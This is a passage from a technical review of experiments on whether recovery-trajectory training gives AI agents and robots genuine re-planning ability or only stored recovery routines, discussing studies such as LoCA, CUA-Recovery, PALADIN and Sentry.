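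Animals tend to abandon a demanding strategy that doesn't earn them more reward, so Akam and colleagues studied a version of the task in which planning does. Common transitions occur 80% of the time, and each state offers one action. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the planner is rewarded on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the simple habit.

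The smaller of the new version's two problems was statistical. When an agent strongly prefers an option, that option is usually the correct one, and correct choices produce more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones. Trials with either of those results therefore tend to start with a strong preference, which makes the agent likely to repeat its choice whatever the outcome. As a result, even an agent using the simple habit appeared to take transitions into account. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the false signal.

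The more serious problem was that an agent could learn a better habit. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that uses the end of the last trial as a cue, which can be a win or a loss in *a* or *b*. The agent learns by ordinary model-free reinforcement which option earns the most reward after each of these four cues. It learns to choose A after a win in *a* or a loss in *b*, and B after a win in *b* or a loss in *a*. The table shows what each agent tends to do after choosing A.

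| What followed the choice of A | Simple habit | Planner | Habit keyed on cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to *a*, win | Repeats A | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Common transition to *a*, loss | Switches to B | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare transition to *b*, win | Repeats A | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare transition to *b*, loss | Switches to B | Repeats A | Repeats A |

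The last two columns are identical, even though the cue-based agent never represents the fact that A usually leads to *a*. When the payoffs swap, its stored values stay the same and only the cues change. It learned a response to each cue during training, so it appears to adapt within a trial or two.

This agent uses only the last trial, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones, so an analysis that looks several trials back can distinguish the two. Akam and colleagues therefore built a stronger version that uses recent wins and losses to estimate which state is currently the rich one, then chooses by a fixed rule based on that estimate. Its choices depend on earlier trials much as the planner's do, and it won about as often. Formal model fitting could still separate the two when given 10 simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, but Akam and colleagues warn that it may not do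 so in real experiments, which have less data and messier subjects.

Such habits take long training to learn because the cues prove reliable only over many swaps. Akam and colleagues doubt that these habits explain most of the human results, since people typically do about 200 trials and are told in advance how the task works. Laboratory animals train for much longer.

An AI agent trained on recovery trajectories is in much the same position as those animals, with an error message in place of "win in *b*". If the same backup tool fixes the same error in thousands of examples, the agent can learn an equivalent table keyed on error messages. An agent could also match the stronger version by inferring from several signs that a server is overloaded or a tool is gone, then carrying out the stored response to that conclusion. It would really be diagnosing the problem, but its choice of a new course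 would still be a routine.

As one remedy, Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. The rule "win in *a*, so choose A" is then wrong half the time. A planner only has to update its estimate of where A leads, while a habit would need cues that combine where the wins occurred with which options led there. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task with such reversals for this reason. For a tool-using agent, the equivalent is to change which tool supplies what while keeping the error messages the same.

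### Changing the rewards or changing the route

Between a habit and a full planner there is another method that stores part of the answer. The *successor representation* records, for each state, how often the agent expects to visit every later state. To value a state, it multiplies each expected number of visits by the current reward there and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′),

where M holds the expected visits and R the rewards.

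Suppose start 1 leads through a middle state to an ending worth 10, and start 2 leads through another middle state to an ending worth 1. If the two rewards are swapped, R changes and an agent using the successor representation immediately prefers start 2. If the rewards stay the same but the middle states now lead to each other's endings, M still links start 1 to the ending worth 10 until the agent makes new trips from the start states.

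| Method | Rewards swapped | Transitions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Keeps the old preference | Keeps the old preference |
| Successor representation | Changes preference | Keeps the old preference |
| Model-based | Changes preference | Changes preference |

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on both changes. Participants learned two sequences of pictures with a reward at the end of each. They then saw the altered sequences only from the middle picture onwards, and rated which starting picture they preferred. Among 58 participants, preferences shifted more after reward swaps than after transition swaps (p < 0.01), and both swaps shifted them far more than a control condition in which nothing changed. People also took longer to answer after a transition swap. None of the three methods alone predicts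 this pattern, but a mixture of the successor representation and model-based planning does.

A second experiment used choices instead of ratings. The odds that a participant switched to the newly better first move were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change. Momennejad and colleagues also included a condition in which a large new reward changed the best move at the second step, and therefore which ending the first move should lead to. People only had to learn about a reward, yet they did about as badly as after a transition change. This is evidence against the explanation that people plan normally but learn new rewards more easily than new transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

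Passing one kind of revaluation test doesn't show that an agent would pass another. An agent with a stored summary of where each course of action leads could cope well when the user changes the goal but fail when a tool starts working differently, so changing what the tools do is the harder test of re-planning.

### The LoCA test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the idea for artificial agents. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two exits at opposite ends, T1 and T2. At first T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so from most places the agent should head for T1. After the agent has learned this, T1's reward drops to 1. The agent then trains only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it learns about the new reward without practising the journey to T2. In the last phase it trains everywhere, with regular tests from starting points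 near the middle.

The score, LoCA regret, is Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ, where fᵢ is the fraction of runs in the i-th test that reach T2 in time and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that heads for T2 from the first test scores zero. On a small grid, a method that learned a model and replanned thoroughly scored zero even when it learned ten times more slowly than usual. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, scored about 14,900. LoCA regret therefore separates planning from learning speed, whereas an ordinary learning curve reflects both.

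MuZero, which learns a model and searches ahead with it, held state-of-the-art results on Atari games at the time. On a version of Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak cart must climb a hill, its best LoCA regret was about 2,240. That was lower than the 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, but clearly above the ideal of zero. PlaNet, another model-based system, never learned the original task, so van Seijen and colleagues gave it no score.

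In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues argued that only the difference between zero and non-zero regret means much. Once an agent trains everywhere again, almost any learning method will eventually find T2, and how quickly it does so may reflect better exploration or features. They therefore tested agents across the whole environment while training was still confined to the zone around T1, and gave a yes-or-no verdict.

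Small design choices determined which methods adapted. Wan and colleagues compared three simple model-based methods that learned the original task about equally well, and only one adapted to the change. One method failed because it updated its values only for the state it was in, so the lower reward at T1 never affected the values of other states. The second used a model that predicted two steps ahead, and those predictions depended on the agent's old behaviour, much like a successor representation. After the change, both earned less than Sarsa(λ), which hadn't adapted at all. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while the other two mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

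PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed to adapt when the reward changed in a task where they controlled a simulated robot arm from images. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) explains that PlaNet searches for a good action while acting, whereas DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy in advance. Searching at run time didn't help PlaNet, because its model was wrong. When the agents kept their old experience, it outweighed the new, and they continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When Wan and colleagues cleared the old experience, the agents learned T1's new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A simpler linear method with a small modification did adapt. Later, the 2023 paper proposed a memory that discards only outdated local experience, and *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024)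 proposed partial models.

Language-model agents usually learn about a change from the transcript rather than through retraining, so these memory problems don't directly apply to them. But what a model learned about a tool in training could still affect its behavior when the transcript shows something different.

### Scoring the first response

The same design works for an agent that uses tools. The experimenter makes a local change that should alter behaviour elsewhere, lets the agent learn about the change without practising the new behaviour, and scores the first response that depends on the change.

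The agent that has to convert €2,000 to pounds might read, before the user makes the request, that the direct rate tool has been permanently withdrawn. An agent that re-plans can go straight to the euro-dollar rate. An agent whose recovery depends on the "404" message will call the withdrawn tool first, receive the message, and only then look for another route. Both may email the right figure, so their success rates could be identical even though their first calls differ.

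Later responses are weaker evidence because each follows more feedback. If one of five remaining tools works, an agent that tries them in random order picks the right one first only 20% of the time, but it always succeeds within five attempts.

The first response needs careful interpretation because a sensible planner might make one quick call to check whether the notice is out of date. The experimenter should decide beforehand whether to count such checks. The experimenter also needs to know that the agent took in the notice, for the same reason that the rats needed to have eaten the pellets when less hungry. Asking the agent during the test could prompt it to plan, but the experimenter can ask a separate copy of the run instead. Copies also let the experimenter collect many first responses from the same starting point, which is impossible with a rat, but repeating one change can't replace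 testing different changes.

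## Experiments that change the recovery examples in training

The tests on rats and reinforcement-learning agents change the subject's situation. A developer can instead change a model's training. The developer trains two copies of the model on the same tasks, one with recovery trajectories and one without, and then gives both the same test. If nothing else differs, the recovery trajectories caused any difference in their scores.

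Training on recoveries can still raise the score in several ways. The agent that converts euros to pounds might choose the right tool first more often and so run into fewer errors. It might run into just as many but be quicker to suspect that something is wrong. It might have learned a particular fix, such as converting through dollars, or it might have become better at working out a fix for itself. Only the last of these is an improvement in online re-planning.

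### Training with and without the fixes

Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o write role-played tasks containing errors and fixes. For each one, GPT-4o starts from a persona, such as a profession or a hobby, and writes a script with places, objects, a task and a list of permitted actions. It also adds irrelevant places and objects to make mistakes likely. It then plays both game master and player in a tabletop role-playing game, so it writes the mistakes, the feedback and the fixes. As game master, it describes what the player observes and flags wrong parameters, illogical moves and actions in the wrong place. As player, it reasons in writing, acts, and corrects the flagged moves. Human annotators who checked a sample of 100 turns agreed with GPT-4 on 94% of the turns it had marked as right but only 82% of those it had marked as wrong, so some of the "errors" were apparently not errors.

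The trained model should learn to make the fixes but not the mistakes. Training therefore maximises

J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ 1(Aᵢ) × log π(Tᵢ, Aᵢ | I, all earlier turns) ],

where π is the model with parameters θ, I is the instructions, and Tᵢ and Aᵢ are the written thought and the action in turn i. The factor 1(Aᵢ) is 1 if the action was correct and 0 if it was a mistake. A mistaken turn adds nothing to the sum, so the model does not learn to produce it. The turn stays in the transcript, however, so the model does learn what to do after it.

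To see which parts mattered, Fu and colleagues trained four versions of a LLaMA-3 model on 8,000 examples each and tested them in five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), moving around a grid (BabyAI), science experiments (SciWorld), planning puzzles (PDDL) and text adventures (Jericho). The table gives success rates in percent, except in the last column, which gives the unweighted average of a separate partial-progress score across the five environments.

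| Training | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.5 | 37.1 | 7.7 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Fixes present, but no training on them | 40.3 | 34.8 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 |
| No errors or fixes in the data | 49.3 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Training on the mistakes as well | 29.9 | 23.2 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 28.2 |

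Removing the recoveries lowered progress by about seven points on average. The differences in success rate are less reliable. Fu and colleagues describe the fall on SciWorld from 7.7% to 4.4% as a drop of about 43%, but the percentages fit a test of 90 tasks, which would mean seven solved tasks against four. On Jericho, 5% would be one game out of 20. On ALFWorld, the model that had seen no errors did slightly better than the full method.

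The comparison also changed more than the recoveries. Fu and colleagues generated a new training set for the version without errors, so the two sets may differ in other ways. Switching off training on the fixes also leaves the model with less text to learn from.

The largest effect came from training on the mistakes. Fu and colleagues note that this contradicts Ye and colleagues (2024), who pretrained small models on synthetic school mathematics in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*. There, solutions with wrong steps, each corrected immediately, produced better reasoning than error-free solutions, even when the training objective included the wrong steps. Both results could easily be right because the settings are so different. Ye and colleagues trained from scratch on a huge supply of uniform problems, whereas Fu and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on a few thousand varied ones.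 Correcting a wrong line of algebra also makes it harmless, but a wrong action has already changed the environment by the time the agent corrects it. The disagreement is about how readily a model copies mistakes, so it tells us little about how a model recovers from them.

### Rewording the actions

Fu and colleagues also tested whether agents had memorised the surface details of a familiar environment. They rewrote ALFWorld's list of available actions in five ways, changing the words or their order but not the meaning. Two earlier agents, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, had trained on ALFWorld, but AgentRefine had not.

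In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) later ran the same test on a system that leaves the acting model unchanged. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct makes five complete attempts at a task, and a second model picks one. The second model was trained, partly on ALFWorld, to predict how well an attempt will turn out.

| System | Original wording | Average of five rewordings | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
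| Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 30.9% | 1.5% |
| AgentGym | 61.9% | 31.2% | 5.9% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4% | 21.2% | 17.9% |
| AgentRM | 54.5% | 52.0% | 48.5% |

Fu and colleagues report averages of 36.9% for Agent-FLAN and 48.5% for AgentRefine, including the run with the original wording. With or without that run, the results show that Agent-FLAN had learned to match particular strings of words, and it lost much of its ability after a change that a person would barely notice.

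LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct was as steady as AgentRefine without any agent training, so AgentRefine's steadiness doesn't show that it had learned to recover. Xia and colleagues also got steady results without changing the acting model. A simpler explanation is that none of these three acting models had trained on ALFWorld's exact phrasing. To show that the recovery examples made AgentRefine steady, Fu and colleagues would have to run the rewordings on the version of their model trained without errors. The test also adds no new failures, since every tool still works and every old plan still succeeds once the agent has translated it into the new words.

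Two SciWorld transcripts are more suggestive. The task mentions a fork in the bedroom. Agent-FLAN searches the kitchen and tries to use drawers and countertops, which exist in ALFWorld but not in SciWorld. AgentRefine tries to go straight to the bedroom and fails, so it goes to the hallway. It wrongly concludes that it can't reach the bedroom, then corrects this when a later observation shows that it can. AgentRefine used new information to reach its goal, but this is one example that Fu and colleagues chose to show, and trying an adjacent room is a common move in text games.

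### Inheriting someone else's mistake

An agent's success rate on whole tasks depends both on how well it avoids errors and on how well it recovers from them. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery separately by starting every test after a mistake. Its agents operate a simulated office computer with up to 17 applications, and some can also use the command line. The researchers chained short tasks into longer workflows, where the result of one part feeds into the next, and ran each workflow automatically to establish the correct value at every step.

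Six agents then attempted the workflows. For each failure, the researchers identified the *root cause*, the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have finished the task. In one case, the agent miscounted a document's ten prize categories as nine and ordered nine trophies, and no error message appeared. Across 619 labelled failures, the median delay between the root cause and the first clear sign of trouble was 17 steps.

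For each test, the researchers replay a failed run up to the root cause, or to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps past it, then hand control to an agent. The agent sees the earlier steps as its own history, gets no warning that anything is wrong, and has up to 100 more steps. There are 2,250 of these starting points, and an agent can't raise its score on any of them by avoiding the original mistake.

The main measure is the Error-Awareness Rate (EAR), the share of runs in which the agent explicitly recognises a problem in the work it inherited. A language model judges this by reading the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the handover, alongside a human description of the mistake. The agent doesn't have to name the exact mistake, and deciding to redo earlier work because it suspects a problem is enough. General caution doesn't count, nor does recognising problems that arise in the agent's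 own later steps.

The training set contains 8,577 recovery trajectories. To create them, the researchers gave the model they would train, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a hint about which step had gone wrong. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the evidence that conflicted with that step, and the one after that named the affected data. If all of these failed, a stronger model made one attempt. The researchers kept the first attempt that finished the task and trained the model to continue in the same way without the hint.

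The control is the copy trained on successful runs. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* also describes this copy and gives the same three EAR figures, so the two titles should count as one experiment. Without this control, any improvement might come only from the model becoming familiar with the applications, the tools and the style of task. In the table, "full completion" means that at least one of three attempts finished the task, and the last column is for ordinary tasks from a clean start.

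| Training data | EAR | Partial completion | Full completion | Full completion, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Familiarity with the workflows explains 3.7 points of the 15.3-point rise in EAR and roughly half of the rise in partial completion. The recoveries account for the rest, but part of their effect may come from practice at taking over a half-finished job, which the test requires. The recovery-trained model got this practice because the recoveries begin in the middle of a long history, whereas the successful runs begin from a clean state. A control trained to take over half-finished jobs that contained no mistakes would have isolated the effect of the recoveries better.

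EAR could also rise because every history in the recovery training set contains a serious mistake, so a model could learn to write that something looks wrong regardless of the history. Hu and colleagues report no test on error-free histories, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare. The clean-start results are somewhat reassuring, because an agent that kept flagging correct work as wrong would probably finish fewer tasks, and this one finished more.

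Noticing the mistake didn't often lead to repairing it. When the handover came 25 steps after the root cause, training raised EAR from 15.6% to 29.0% and partial completion from 3.9% to 14.3%, but full completion stayed at zero. It was also zero at 20 steps. Each agent sees only its 20 most recent screenshots, so by 25 steps the one that shows the mistake has gone and the agent has to reconstruct what happened. (The later starting points also come from a different mix of failures, because a failure that became obvious early can't supply one.)

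The trained model did better than the much stronger Kimi-K3 on Kimi-K3's own failures if it took over early. At the root cause, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. At 20 steps, Kimi-K3 completed 23.1% and the trained model 15.2%.

Other agents also often notice a problem without repairing it. Averaged over the six original agents, 15.6% of runs that recognised the inherited problem went on to pass, compared with 12.2% of runs that did not recognise it. Some of the runs that passed without recognising the problem may have needed no repair, because in 12.7% of the failures the only fault was that the agent ran out of steps, and the handover provides more.

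How the researchers obtained the recoveries suggests what training added. They list 3,350 attempts by the stronger model, each supplying at most one trajectory, so Qwen3.5-35B-A3B must have written at least 60% of its training examples itself. It could already carry out those repairs when someone pointed out the faulty step. Training taught it to start such repairs unprompted, which fits the clear gain in detection and the small gain in completion. These results are much weaker evidence that the model got better at devising repairs.

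### Better first attempts or better corrections

Recovery examples might also help by preventing mistakes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *First Try Matters*, using models that write long chains of reasoning about mathematics problems. These models often continue to check or reconsider an answer after reaching it. The researchers used another language model to find every answer in the text, and called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is *corrective* if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

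Across eight models and five sets of problems, over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

They then varied the share of corrective examples in training while keeping the problems the same. Each of about 6,000 problems had two correct solutions, one in which a wrong answer gets corrected and one in which every answer along the way is right. They built five training sets by using the corrected solution for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems. The table shows, for each training set, how often a wrong answer was followed by a right one.

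| Share of problems with a corrected solution | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Neither column shows a trend, and each model's accuracy also stayed within two percentage points. Training on thousands of worked examples of a mistake and its correction made the models no better at correcting mistakes than training on examples without mistakes.

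Training on longer reflections did help, but mainly by improving the models' first answers. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after the first through sixth appearance of an answer and trained separate models on equal amounts of text from each version. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, adding 7.7 points to first-answer accuracy and 0.1 points through reflection.

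Training can target correction more directly, as in SCoRe, a form of reinforcement learning that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts a problem twice and earns extra reward for improving on its first answer. They reported gains in self-correction and found that training a model to imitate recorded corrections was not enough. These findings are compatible with the flat results above, because the reinforcement learning that Kang and colleagues examined rewarded correct final answers and gave no extra reward for changing an answer.

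A model reconsidering its algebra has only its own earlier text to go on, whereas an agent whose tool returns "404" has learned something about the world. Responding to that new information may be easier to teach than doubting oneself, so the mathematics result doesn't show that recovery trajectories fail to teach recovery. It does show that a higher score after such training can come almost entirely from better first attempts. Better first attempts could also explain Fu and colleagues' success rates, because they don't report how often each model recovered from its errors. In CUA-Recovery, they can't explain recovery from the inherited mistake, which is already present when the task starts. They could still explain the results on clean-start tasks, where recovery training more than doubled the completion rate.

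### Robots that return to the old path

Two robot studies show how much recovery a system can gain without making a new plan. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, trained simulated robot arms to return to a demonstrated path using only ordinary demonstrations, with no recoveries in them. Their method is called PARS. From each observation the robot predicts its next 20 actions. During training, PARS takes a moment from a demonstration and slightly alters the robot's reading of its own joints and gripper, as if the arm had drifted. It then asks only that the last 10 of the 20 predicted actions match the demonstration. The training loss is

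ℓ(f(o), a) + λ × ℓ(f(õ)₁₁₋₂₀, a₁₁₋₂₀),

where o is the original observation, õ the altered one, f the robot's prediction, a the demonstrated actions, ℓ a measure of mismatch and λ a weight. The first 10 actions from the altered position are free, so the robot can use them to get back on course.

Ordinary noise training also alters the reading but keeps the original 20 actions as the target, which teaches the robot to ignore the drift. Across 51 simulated tasks and six kinds of policy, noise training changed average success by between −3 and +3 points, while PARS raised it by between 7 and 12. The PARS figures use the best setting for each task, which probably inflates them. Park and Lee also started the policies from positions off the demonstrated path. Four of the six ended their predicted movement closer to the demonstrations than they began, and the other two drifted away less than before.

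No demonstration contained the movement that brings the arm back, so the robot isn't replaying a stored recovery, but it always returns to the old path. If a box blocked that path, nothing in the training objective would lead the robot to look for another. By the definitions used here, this is a flexible recovery routine. It raised success by about as much as many methods that add recovery data.

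In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of recovery data used to train a real two-armed robot. A person disturbed each trial by moving the object, blocking an arm or forcing a grip to slip. On pouring water and folding a towel, a model trained only on successful demonstrations completed 20% of the disturbed trials. The full method completed 30% with 50 human-guided recoveries per task, 65% with 100 and 75% with 200. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, 10 per task.

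The recoveries did not produce this rise on their own. Liufu and colleagues also attach a value between 0 and 1 to every moment of the training data. Successful and corrective movements get 1, and movements that led to a mistake get 0. At each step of a failed run, the value is a score for how closely the run resembles success, multiplied by (1 − t/T)³, where t is the current step and T is the length of the run. The multiplier is 1 at the start and 1/8 halfway through, so the sensible early movements keep most of their value. When the robot is operating, it always receives the value 1, an instruction to act as the best examples did.

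In the towel task, training on the largest recovery set without these values gave 20% success on disturbed towels, no better than training on successes alone. Adding the values to the same data raised this to 70%. Adding raw recoveries without separating the mistakes from the corrections was worse still, and cut success on undisturbed towels from 40% to zero. Fu and colleagues found a similar result in text environments, where training on the mistakes hurt performance more than leaving out the recoveries. So when recovery data doesn't help, the reason may be how the developers labelled it.

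The robot has no failure detector, and its policy uses only the current observation. It responds to a slipped towel because a slipped towel looks different from a held one. It keeps no record of earlier drops, so if someone pulled the towel away ten times, it could not use the first nine to decide to try something else. Liufu and colleagues claim only that their method covers the families of failure it has observed.

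### Which explanations a gain leaves open

A gain from recovery data is good evidence that the data caused it, at least when the control is as close as the one in CUA-Recovery, but it is poor evidence about the mechanism. The gain is about as likely if the agent learned a recovery routine as if it learned to re-plan, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. For example, the success of the robot that returns to its demonstrated path rose by around ten points, although no part of the system made a new plan. PALADIN's recovery trajectories and failure bank brought a large improvement to its agents, which could also be explained by either routines or re-planning.

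If training on recovery examples produces no gain, that doesn't settle the question either, because a model that could already re-plan well might learn nothing from them.

Developers can tell whether an agent has stored particular fixes or learned a general way of finding them only if they vary the test along with the training. Suppose, hypothetically, that recovery examples about timeouts and dead tools raise an agent's recovery rate on those failures from 20% to 60%. If the agent has stored particular fixes, its rate on an unrelated failure, such as a renamed database field, should stay near 20%. If it has learned a general way of finding fixes, that rate should rise too, perhaps to 45%. Of the experiments above, CUA-Recovery comes closest to such a test because it uses separate workflows for training and testing, but it builds both from the same pool of short tasks and draws the failures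 from the same six agents. None of these experiments removed a whole kind of failure from training and then tested the agent on it.

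## Tests on kinds of failure left out of training

A failure can be new to an agent in several ways, and recovery routines can cope with most of them. Researchers use words such as "novel" and "unseen" for all of them, so a claim that recovery skills generalise is hard to interpret unless readers know exactly what was new. The examples in the table use the agent that converts euros to pounds.

| What is new | Example | Can a recovery routine pass? |
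|---|---|---|
| The task | Training included timeouts during euro conversions. In the test, a timeout interrupts a conversion from yen to francs. | Yes. The error and the right response are both familiar. |
| The tool | A weather service that never appeared in training times out. | Yes, if the routine depends on the error and not on the tool. |
| The wording of a known error | The rate tool returns "no answer from upstream" instead of the usual "timeout". | Yes, if the agent matches errors by similarity or meaning. A table of exact messages fails. |
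| The failure mode, with a familiar remedy | The rate tool reaches a daily quota, which never happened in training. A second rate tool works, as it did when tools were dead. | Often. A general habit of swapping tools is enough. |
| The failure mode, with a remedy never shown | No tool supplies the euro-pound rate, and training included no conversions through a third currency. | Only by luck or by trying everything. |
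| The combination of failures | The rate tool is dead and the second one times out once. Training included both faults, but never in the same task. | Yes, if the stored remedies work one after another. |

Stored remedies don't work for some combinations of failures because one remedy prevents another from working. For example, an agent at a command line might have learned to delete cached files when the disk is full, and to install missing programs from the cache when the network is down. If the disk fills up while the network is down, the agent may delete the file it needs to install a missing program.

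Robots show similar differences. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a model that helps robot arms correct failures. The model raised success by an average of 17.4% on three tasks with objects it had never encountered, and it raised cube-stacking success on an unfamiliar arm from 56% to 76%. The paper attributes these gains to the similarity of failures across tasks, but that similarity would also let a recovery routine transfer. In *Recova* (2026), the robot chooses among recoveries it already has. If none is suitable, a person demonstrates a new one, which the robot can use next time.

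### What "novel" meant in PALADIN

PALADIN is a good case for checking a claim of generalisation because it has both recovery trajectories and a bank of example failures. Vuddanti and colleagues built a "generalization set" from unused requests and injected errors that weren't in the bank. They say the recoveries these errors require were unseen in training.

However, an error missing from the bank can still resemble errors in the training data. That data covered seven broad classes of error, including calls to nonexistent tools, invalid arguments and incomplete outputs, so a new error could easily belong to one of them. There were also only four basic kinds of response: retrying, reformatting the request, switching tools, and stopping. The new errors were therefore probably either familiar errors in new wording or new kinds of failure that called for a familiar response.

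The grading also favoured familiar recoveries, because GPT-5 judged the results against a list of expected ones. GPT-5 had also written the recoveries used in training and simulated the tools in the test.

One baseline suggests how well a recovery routine could do on the main test. The researchers built a version of an earlier method, CRITIC, in which a second model detects an error and the agent chooses from a list of recovery actions prepared for that type of error. The agent can make up to three attempts and has a 70% chance of having access to the list. With Gemma-3-12B, this baseline recovered from 76.3% of failures, compared with 23.8% for the untrained model and 89.7% for PALADIN. The baseline never has to devise a recovery, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of re-planning.

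The researchers also removed the lookup that finds the most similar failure in the bank. The table shows recovery rates.

| Model | Untrained | PALADIN without the lookup | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

The lookup, which ignores the task's goal and is plainly a routine, accounts for between about a third and just over half of each model's gain. According to a caption in the paper, this comparison used unseen error types. If so, the remedy stored with the most similar failure often worked for an error outside the bank, so many of these errors didn't need a new remedy. The rest of the gain came from training and could reflect either routines or re-planning.

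Two of the paper's claims about generalisation need caution. In the abstract, Vuddanti and colleagues report "retaining 95.2% recovery performance on unseen tool APIs", which could mean a recovery rate of 95.2%. Their list of contributions instead gives the figure as 95.2% of training performance, which for the Gemma model would be a recovery rate of about 85.4%. No table in the paper settles which is correct. On either reading, the figure concerns new tools, which a routine can often handle. They add in an appendix that repairs to malformed outputs transferred well, while most of the remaining errors involved tool-specific details of logging in and paging through results. This is what one would expect if the agent had learned general remedies but not how to work out specific ones.

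The other problem is that the results quoted for unseen errors almost all match those of the main test. The paper gives three rates for each of the four models: recovery, task success, and how often the agent avoided falsely claiming success. Eleven of the twelve figures are identical to the main results after rounding. The exception is Gemma's task success, at 87.4% instead of 78.4%, which looks like two swapped digits. Separate tests with different errors would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so the passage on unseen errors probably repeats the main results. If it does, it contains no separate measurement of generalisation.

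### A playbook that works on new tasks

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps its recovery knowledge in an explicit playbook outside the agent. It checks each action the agent proposes, along with the agent's five most recent steps. If the action has an invalid format, Sentry prompts the agent to correct it. If the agent is stuck in a loop or relying on unsupported claims, Sentry identifies the type of failure and retrieves up to five lessons recorded for that type. A lesson might be to broaden a search after several searches return nothing relevant. Sentry then monitors the next ten steps and adds a new lesson only if the agent has overcome the problem.

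The researchers filled the playbook using 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others, with Qwen3.5-9B as the agent. The average reward in a simulated online shop rose from 0.186 to 0.495. On a set of recorded web tasks, the average share of steps completed rose from 42.1% to 72.9%.

The tasks were new, but Sentry used the same failure categories and matching procedure throughout. Its lessons could transfer because the same kinds of failure occurred again. A table that pairs failure types with advice should transfer in this way, so success on new tasks doesn't by itself show re-planning. The agent may have re-planned when it applied the advice to its own situation, but showing that would require separate evidence.

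It is also unclear how much the stored lessons contributed. In another experiment, Sentry started with an empty playbook and learned over the course of 100 tasks. The agent scored 0.468 in the shop and completed 73.6% of the steps on the web tasks, and the baselines were almost the same as before. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, but the similar results suggest that Sentry's checks and general repair instructions produced much of the improvement.

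Ji and colleagues also show how a fixed response can go wrong in a new situation. An earlier system, AgentGuard, warns the agent when its actions leave a web page unchanged. In one task, the warning got the agent out of a search loop. In another, the agent was correctly selecting product options, which also left the page unchanged. The warning prompted it to leave the page, and it lost its selections.

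### New positions, the same recoveries

*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced FSR-Bench, a robot benchmark in which every test starts after something has gone wrong. It has 36 scenarios across five tasks. In the 21 easy scenarios, such as a missed grasp, a single correction is usually enough. The other 15 need several steps or more than one arm, for instance because an object has tipped over or is blocking the target.

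The training and test failures differed in a limited way. The researchers chose training displacements evenly from a preset range, but drew test displacements from the pattern of errors that robots had actually made. A hypothetical robot might train on objects displaced by 0 to 5 centimetres, then face a test in which most are about 2 centimetres out of place. A robot cannot pass by replaying a recorded movement, because the exact position is new. But a flexible routine that moves the gripper to wherever the object is can pass, because the training data includes 50 corrections for each type of recovery in the test.

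CARE itself works much like this. Before the task starts, GPT-4.1 divides it into stages and lists possible corrections for each. While the robot works, a monitor measures the positions of the gripper and the objects, then signals the robot to continue, make a listed adjustment or repeat the step. With the same training data, choosing among corrections listed in advance raised the recovery rate of a robot model called π0 from 38.8% to 57.2% on the easy scenarios and from 15.8% to 21.2% on the hard ones. The average gain across three models and both difficulty levels was 7.5 percentage points.

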